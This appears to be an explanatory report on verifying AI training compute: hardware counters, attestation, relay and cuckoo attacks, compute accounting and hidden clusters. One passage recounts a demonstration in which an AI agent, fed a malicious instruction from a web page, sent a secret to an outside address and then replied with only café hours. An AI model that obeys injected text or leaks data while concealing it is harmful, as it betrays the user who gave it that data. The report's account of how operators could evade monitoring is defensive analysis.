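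One tool can report several quantities, so its name alone doesn't identify what a reading measures. On GPUs from the H100's generation onward, nvidia-smi can also display hardware counters, including one for the tensor cores (*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, 2026). An audit agreement should therefore name the counter as well as the program that reads it.

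Tensor-core activity is the most useful of these counters, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that it records busy cycles whatever the number format, so it isn't a count of operations. On an H100 at full clock speed, 40% activity means about 4.0 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 7.9 × 10^14 with 8-bit numbers, and 2.0 × 10^14 with the TF32 format.

A developer could understate a run's compute without altering any readings, by misreporting the number format. If a 16-bit run took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer claimed it used TF32, the same authentic readings would give 7.5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. NVIDIA's profiling tools can count the operations in each format separately, but they slow the job, so they suit spot checks better than 60 days of monitoring.

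The tensor cores also do work that the model formula leaves out. GPU programs divide matrices into fixed-size tiles and fill any incomplete tile with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2% to 3% extra operations for large matrices whose dimensions suit the tiles, but the extra could exceed 50% for small matrices.

Chip-hours are an even less accurate measure of the number of operations performed. On the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, half the jobs kept their GPU's processor blocks busy less than 5% of the time on average.

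Random errors are a smaller problem because averaging reduces them, though it doesn't correct a wrong definition. A GPU's clock speed fluctuates even during a steady job, but when Pedersen and colleagues sampled it every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the average utilisation was within about 0.22 percentage points of the figure from more frequent samples.

### Software that changes after it loads

A software measurement describes a program before it runs. The host can send a fresh quote every hour, but the digests in it still date from when the software loaded, so the quote can look the same after an attacker has taken over the agent.

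For example, a monitoring agent might copy each job's name into a space for 64 characters without checking the length. A longer name would overwrite neighbouring memory, which might include the address of the agent's next instruction. Whoever chose the name could then make the agent run its existing instructions in an order its programmers never intended. This is a *control-flow attack*, which ordinary attestation misses because the agent's code is unchanged, as *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) explains.

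Data can also cause a program without such a bug to misbehave. In a demonstration for their CORDE system, Shiina and colleagues gave an AI agent a made-up secret and told it not to share the secret. When they later asked for a café's opening hours, the agent read a web page containing a malicious instruction, sent the secret to an outside address, and replied with only the opening hours. Its software measurement would have been the same before and after. A monitoring agent is much simpler but also depends on outside data. If its settings aren't part of the software measurement, an operator could change them to leave out half the GPUs.

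*Runtime attestation* collects evidence while a program is running. One form, *control-flow attestation*, records the jumps between parts of the program so that a verifier can check them against the paths the program should take. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, compare this method with *control-flow integrity*, which tries to block illegitimate jumps as they happen. Blocking these jumps protects the machine, but an auditor also needs evidence that the protection worked.

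The most detailed form logs every jump. If a processor core made 100 million jumps a second and each took up four bytes, the log would grow by 400 megabytes a second, or about 2 petabytes in 60 days. The log for a small agent would be much smaller. Sheinberg and colleagues' monitoring program takes about 800 microseconds to read four GPUs, so at the same rate of jumps and one reading a minute, its log would reach about 28 gigabytes in 60 days, before compression. The verifier would also need a map of every legitimate path, which is much harder to produce for the driver and the kernel than for the agent.

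*HPCCFA* (2026) uses the processor's performance counters to check a protected program's execution path. It detects deviations but does not prevent them. After detecting one, the system can stop the compromised program from leaking data.

An attack that changes only data may not alter the program's execution path. If the agent multiplies each reading by a calibration factor and an attacker changes the factor from 1 to 0.45, a true 40% becomes 18% while every jump stays the same. *Data-flow attestation* adds the program's inputs to the evidence, which could expose the false factor. But if the driver supplied the false 18%, even a complete record would show only that the agent processed its input correctly.

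### An honest machine answers for a dishonest one

An operator could train a model on a host whose agent reports false measurements and keep a second host running the approved software. When the auditor sends a nonce to the training host, the operator forwards it to the second host, whose TPM returns a genuine quote. Bryan Parno, a security researcher, named this the *cuckoo attack* in 2008. The auditor can tell from the nonce that the quote is fresh, but not which machine produced it.

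The operator can't alter readings that the approved agent signs, but it can have the agent report on decoys, so that the readings accurately describe the wrong GPUs. To hide 52% of the computing in the running example, the operator would need nearly idle decoys for 650 of its 1,250 hosts. Each decoy would need eight GPUs for the agent to report on, or 5,200 in total. At $30,000 each, the low end of the range that Sheinberg and colleagues give for Blackwell GPUs, they would cost $156 million. That would deter many operators, but one that owns 100,000 GPUs may already have enough to spare.

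A similar problem affects the connection between an auditor and a host. Encrypted internet connections commonly use a protocol called TLS, which begins with a *handshake* in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. *Attested TLS* adds evidence about the server's software. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues point out in *Separate but Together* that the client also needs a guarantee that the connection ends inside the protected environment. Otherwise, an auditor could check one machine and receive readings from another.

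In a *diversion attack*, the attacker redirects a connection to a machine they have compromised. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker on the network can do this with the attestation key of any machine in the world. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines designs, including one from Intel, that send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. Under these designs, the client can check what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

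In a *relay attack*, the attacker makes the client accept evidence from a different, genuine machine. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven defences that put one or more values from the connection into the evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven stopped relays. Four of the defences used a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or the "early exporter", which both sides derive from the client's opening message. The other three combined the attestation nonce with the public key, the early exporter or both.

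If the evidence contains only the TLS nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine server and pass the evidence back without stealing a key. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Several products and projects used these two kinds of evidence.

| Product or project | Value in the evidence | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attestation nonce and public key | Flaw acknowledged publicly in February; still no patch in late March |
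| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Attestation nonce and public key | Advisory in July; still vulnerable in September |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Attestation nonce and public key | Archived in July |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | TLS nonce; attestation nonce and public key in an updated specification | Still vulnerable in September |
| Privasys | Nothing tied to the TLS session | Replaced two implementations in September |

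The public vulnerability catalogue lists the Cocos flaw as CVE-2026-33697. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, including those released after a complete redesign of the attested TLS code, on both AMD and Intel processors. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a notorious TLS bug from 2014. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system and missed the relay attack. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) notes that the review didn't use formal methods such as ProVerif.

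To exploit the Cocos flaw, an attacker must extract the server's temporary private key through physical access or attacks that leak data from the processor, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider but a smaller one for an operator with physical access, since the TEE.fail researchers extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine. An operator that supplies the key to the virtual machine doesn't need to extract it.

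The attestation report commits to the agent's public key, which shows that approved software chose the compute log's signing key but doesn't rule out that someone else has a copy of it.

### Repairing the connection

Sardar and colleagues propose a partial repair within the handshake. It mixes a secret shared by the two ends into the evidence and changes what the server signs. This ties the evidence to the keys that protect the handshake, but not to the keys that later encrypt the readings.

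They prefer *post-handshake attestation*, in which the server supplies evidence only after the secure connection exists. It takes slightly longer, but the server can repeat it later on the same connection. Sardar, who co-wrote the proposal, described it in the talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* while its formal analysis was still under way.

TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), also ties the evidence to the current connection, without requiring changes to the application or its TLS library. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead lets the client check which organisation the machine at the other end of the connection belongs to, on the grounds that diversion is a threat only if that machine is open to physical attack. This check would reassure a bank that trusts its cloud provider, but not an auditor who suspects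 the organisation that owns the machine.

None of these repairs stops a cuckoo attack by the operator. A properly tied connection shows that the auditor has reached approved software, but that software can be running on a decoy while the training continues on another host.

### Tying readings to the right machine and the right code

An inspector can rule out a relay by disconnecting a server from every network and requesting a quote over a direct cable. The inspector then records the attestation key, so that later quotes signed with it count only for that server. The inspector has to visit each server once, and again only if someone replaces its TPM or moves the TPM to another machine.

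Timing might provide a similar check for GPUs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* measures how long each processor block takes to reach different regions of memory through the GPU's shared cache. If the pattern of delays were stable and distinctive enough, an auditor could use it to recognise a particular GPU. A dishonest host could still forward the test to that GPU, so the auditor would also have to control where the test ran.

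The most direct remedy for false values from the driver is to have the GPU sign its own readings. The signature wouldn't show whether the counter measured the right quantity, so the GPU should also sign the number format and the clock speed.

A smaller agent has fewer bugs for an attacker to exploit. Sheinberg and colleagues wrote their agent in a few hundred lines of C, which a reviewer can read closely. But the agent gets its values from DCGM, which depends on the driver, so a reviewer who read only the agent would miss most of the code that could falsify a reading.

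*Reproducible builds* let anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the same file, so an auditor can confirm that an approved digest belongs to the code the reviewers read. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent and parts of its driver, but most of the software behind its GPU confidential computing remains closed, so outsiders can't check the GPU's firmware this way.

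Published code can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues compared utilisation figures from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training software, with the hardware counters and found two large counting errors, both caused by the software. In one case, it treated every layer of a mixed model as the same type and reported 24.51% utilisation when the counters gave 15.56%. After NVIDIA corrected the formula, the two figures for a similar model differed by less than one percentage point.

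That comparison worked because nobody was falsifying either figure. An operator that controls the host can change both figures to match, so an auditor needs at least one reading from outside the operator's control, such as from a separate power meter or a timing test that uses the auditor's own clock.

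## Whether all the computing has been reported

A log can leave out an entire training run even if every reading in it is true. Suppose a developer trains two models and lets the monitoring agent record only one. The signatures on the recorded entries are still valid, and the inclusion and consistency proofs still pass, because they cover only what entered the log. Some logs also support proofs that no entry has a given label, but such a proof would pass whether the second run never happened or was never recorded.

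To find out whether any computing is missing from the reports, the verifier needs a total from another source. If it knows how many chips the developer has and how long they could have run, it can calculate the most computing they could have done, then subtract the work it has confirmed to see how much is unaccounted for.

### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this subtraction *compute accounting*. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, for example by re-running samples. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out the method in more detail. It treats unreported work on known clusters separately from undeclared clusters, because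 the subtraction is only as accurate as the chip count it starts from.

Take a developer with 20,000 chips over 30 days:

20,000 × 30 × 24 = 14.4 million chip-hours

A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the cluster could perform about 2 × 10^25 in total. If verified jobs and confirmed idle time account for 95% of the chip-hours, the other 5% is 720,000 chip-hours, or about 10^24 operations. This is a tenth of what a run of 10^25 operations would need, so the verifier can rule out a run of that size. It can't rule out a run of 10^24, which is the limit in the strictest of the treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews.

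An unexplained 5% matters more with a larger cluster or a longer period. For 100,000 chips over 60 days, it comes to about 10^25 operations. The developer with 20,000 chips would reach the same figure in ten months. Because the developer could pause a run and resume it later, the verifier should carry each month's unexplained amount forward.

It is also hard to establish how many chip-hours a verified job used. If a developer says a job took 10 million chip-hours when it took 8 million, the developer can use the other 2 million for something else. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to limit this overreporting.

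| How the verifier estimates the total | How much of it a declared job explains | Why an honest developer might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Count the hours that the chips were running | The job's operations, divided by what an efficiently run chip does in an hour | Its software was less efficient than the verifier assumed |
| Estimate operations from power use | The job's operations, plus a fixed allowance for recomputation | It recomputed more than the allowance |
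| Count the hours that the chips were running | The hours in which power use or data traffic matched the pattern expected from the job | The pattern changed for a harmless reason |

The resulting errors can be large with the first method. Suppose the developer spent all 14.4 million chip-hours on one declared job at 40% utilisation, but the verifier assumes an efficient developer would reach 50%. The verifier then calculates that the job needed only 11.5 million chip-hours, so an honest developer appears to be hiding 20% of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what developers achieve in practice, and perhaps helping less efficient developers reach it.

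A verifier can avoid this problem if it can show that some chips could not have taken part in a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that chips exchange in ordinary large-scale training. The verifier would then not need to know how efficiently the chips worked. However, newer training methods exchange much less data, and the paper acknowledges that they may make such limits ineffective.

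### Heartbeats, power and certificates

A monitoring agent can make gaps in its log visible by numbering its entries and writing one, called a *heartbeat*, at fixed intervals, even when the GPUs are idle. If the agent writes one a minute and the numbers jump from 9,000 to 9,601, then 600 entries, or ten hours, are missing. If the numbers are consecutive but the times jump by ten hours, the agent wasn't running. In both cases, the verifier has 80 chip-hours to account for on a host with eight GPUs. Outside witnesses should receive the log heads on schedule, so that the operator can't fill the gap later.

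The missing hours matter only if the chips were working, and a power meter outside the host can help establish whether they were. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. If the operator says a host was switched off for those ten hours but the meter shows eight kilowatts throughout, the explanation is false.

Heartbeats from approved software also don't show that the same software controlled the chips between log entries. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest a counter on the chip that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Alternatively, the verifier could send queries at random times and require a very fast answer.

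*Workload certificates* would account for individual jobs. In Baker and colleagues' design, approved software on the chips signs a statement of which code and data produced a particular result. Since a dishonest operator could simply withhold a certificate, they describe several safeguards:

- **A permanent count.** Each chip signs the number of certificates it has issued, which exposes missing ones in the same way that a TPM's counter exposes missing log heads.
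- **Proof of continuous power.** A chip without permanent storage could keep the count in ordinary memory, which is lost when the power goes off. The chip would therefore also report how long it had been running, or return a password that the verifier gave it at startup.
- **Chip-hours on each certificate.** If the operator withholds a certificate, the hours on it remain unexplained in the overall account.
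- **Acknowledgements.** Chips could restrict their own functions unless the verifier confirmed that it had received their certificates.

The certificates, like the receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose, would cover only chips equipped to issue them. Baker and colleagues also doubt that the security features in current AI chips, or the next generation, are robust enough for this purpose.

### Honest gaps

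Crashes explain less missing time than an operator might claim. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the rate of hardware failures in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B at one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the cluster in the example would have 288 failures in 30 days. Even if each failure took an eight-GPU host out of service for a full day, the cluster would lose about 55,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the total.

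Recomputation can create a much larger discrepancy. A developer that repeats the whole forward pass to save memory performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. If the verifier estimates operations from power use and does not allow for recomputation, a quarter of them will be unexplained. If the allowance is generous, a developer could recompute less and use the difference for other work. Baker and colleagues' strictest option is to forbid recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient.

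Idle time could be larger still, and an operator's word that its chips were idle isn't evidence. A low reading on an outside power meter is better. For chips the operator doesn't expect to need, the verifier could also use Monfared and colleagues' memory challenge.

Some gaps will remain ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly forceful responses. Suppose 7% of the chip-hours are unexplained. The verifier first asks for clarification, and a repair record may explain them. If it doesn't, the verifier re-runs more of the jobs from those hosts and interviews more of the staff. It could then ask for more revealing test results or, if the developer agrees, read the code. The last step, reserved for extreme cases, is to demand that the developer switch off a cluster during the investigation.

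These steps have precedents in arms control. Some treaties set up a permanent commission where experts from both sides discuss ambiguities, and nuclear inspectors sometimes retake a facility's whole inventory after an unclear finding. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for gaps that nobody can resolve, because otherwise a developer could spread a large violation across many small gaps.

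### Split runs and padded accounts

For rented chips, the cloud provider can do much of the accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that each provider add up a customer's jobs and compare the sum with the chip-hours it billed. But if a customer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations equally between three providers, each sees only 4 × 10^24. The paper therefore proposes that providers share information. They could limit the intrusion by sharing it only for customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter. They would also have to recognise when accounts under different names belong to the same customer.

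An account can also balance because the developer has claimed too much work. If the developer counts a job of 10^24 operations twice, the second entry accounts for about 700,000 chip-hours that the job never used, almost all of the 5% gap in the example. Baker and colleagues would look for nearly identical jobs and for calculations that have no effect on the result. They would also require a re-run to reproduce the intermediate values as well as the final answer. They expect unnecessary calculations to be the hardest form of padding to detect.

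### Chips and clusters that nobody declared

If the developer in the example has 25,000 chips, the 5,000 unreported chips could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in 30 days without leaving a gap in the account. A list of chips from the manufacturer would expose the difference. Customs records could help trace chips that crossed a border, and inspectors could compare serial numbers with both sets of records.

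Such lists are feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. This is harder for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the remaining 4.5 million are also traceable, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

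The other approach is to look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings and use similar amounts of power. If the owner is concealing the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

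| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation | Would a verifier find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | About 290 days | Much less likely, even without concealment |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 H100s | Under 3 days | Probably, but not certainly if the owner conceals it |

A cluster near the limit of detection could therefore exceed the EU's threshold in a month. The limit is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not study concealment in depth and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites.

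A developer might not need one large site for a large training run. Rahman simulated training spread over many small clusters, each too small to require registration under any current proposal. The simulated runs exceeded every legal threshold examined, including the EU's. Reaching 10^25 operations this way cost roughly three times as much as training in one place. These results extrapolate a long way, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

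Dispersed training is inefficient, so the developer has to obtain more chips, which makes chip registries more useful. Installing and maintaining the extra chips also takes more staff, any of whom could report the training. Rahman therefore recommends registries, whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections, and expects registries and whistleblowers to work better against companies than against states. Many people work on a large model even when its training is not dispersed. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Llama 3, but they expect whistleblowing to become a weaker safeguard as AI systems take over more of the work.

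### What each approach can detect

| Approach | Unreported work on declared chips | Undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking reports | Invoices and electricity bills limit the total but rarely identify a job | Sales records, customs records and staff can all reveal them |
| Hardware attestation | Certificate counts could expose withheld records, if the hardware is secure | No evidence, unless chips need the verifier's approval to keep working |
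| Tamper-evident logs | Sequence numbers and heartbeats expose missing time on monitored hosts | No evidence |
| Measurement from outside the machine | Power meters and network taps can detect activity that matches no record | Satellites can find large sites, but meters and taps work only at known ones |

Baker and colleagues point out that a developer will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect. If the verifier has excellent logs but no independent list of chips, the developer can use chips that aren't in the logs, and extra spending on the logs would achieve little.

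Counting chips is also one of the quicker checks to put in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could begin counting chips in data centres within a year if governments gave them access, whereas secure processors that monitor each chip's work would take two to five years.
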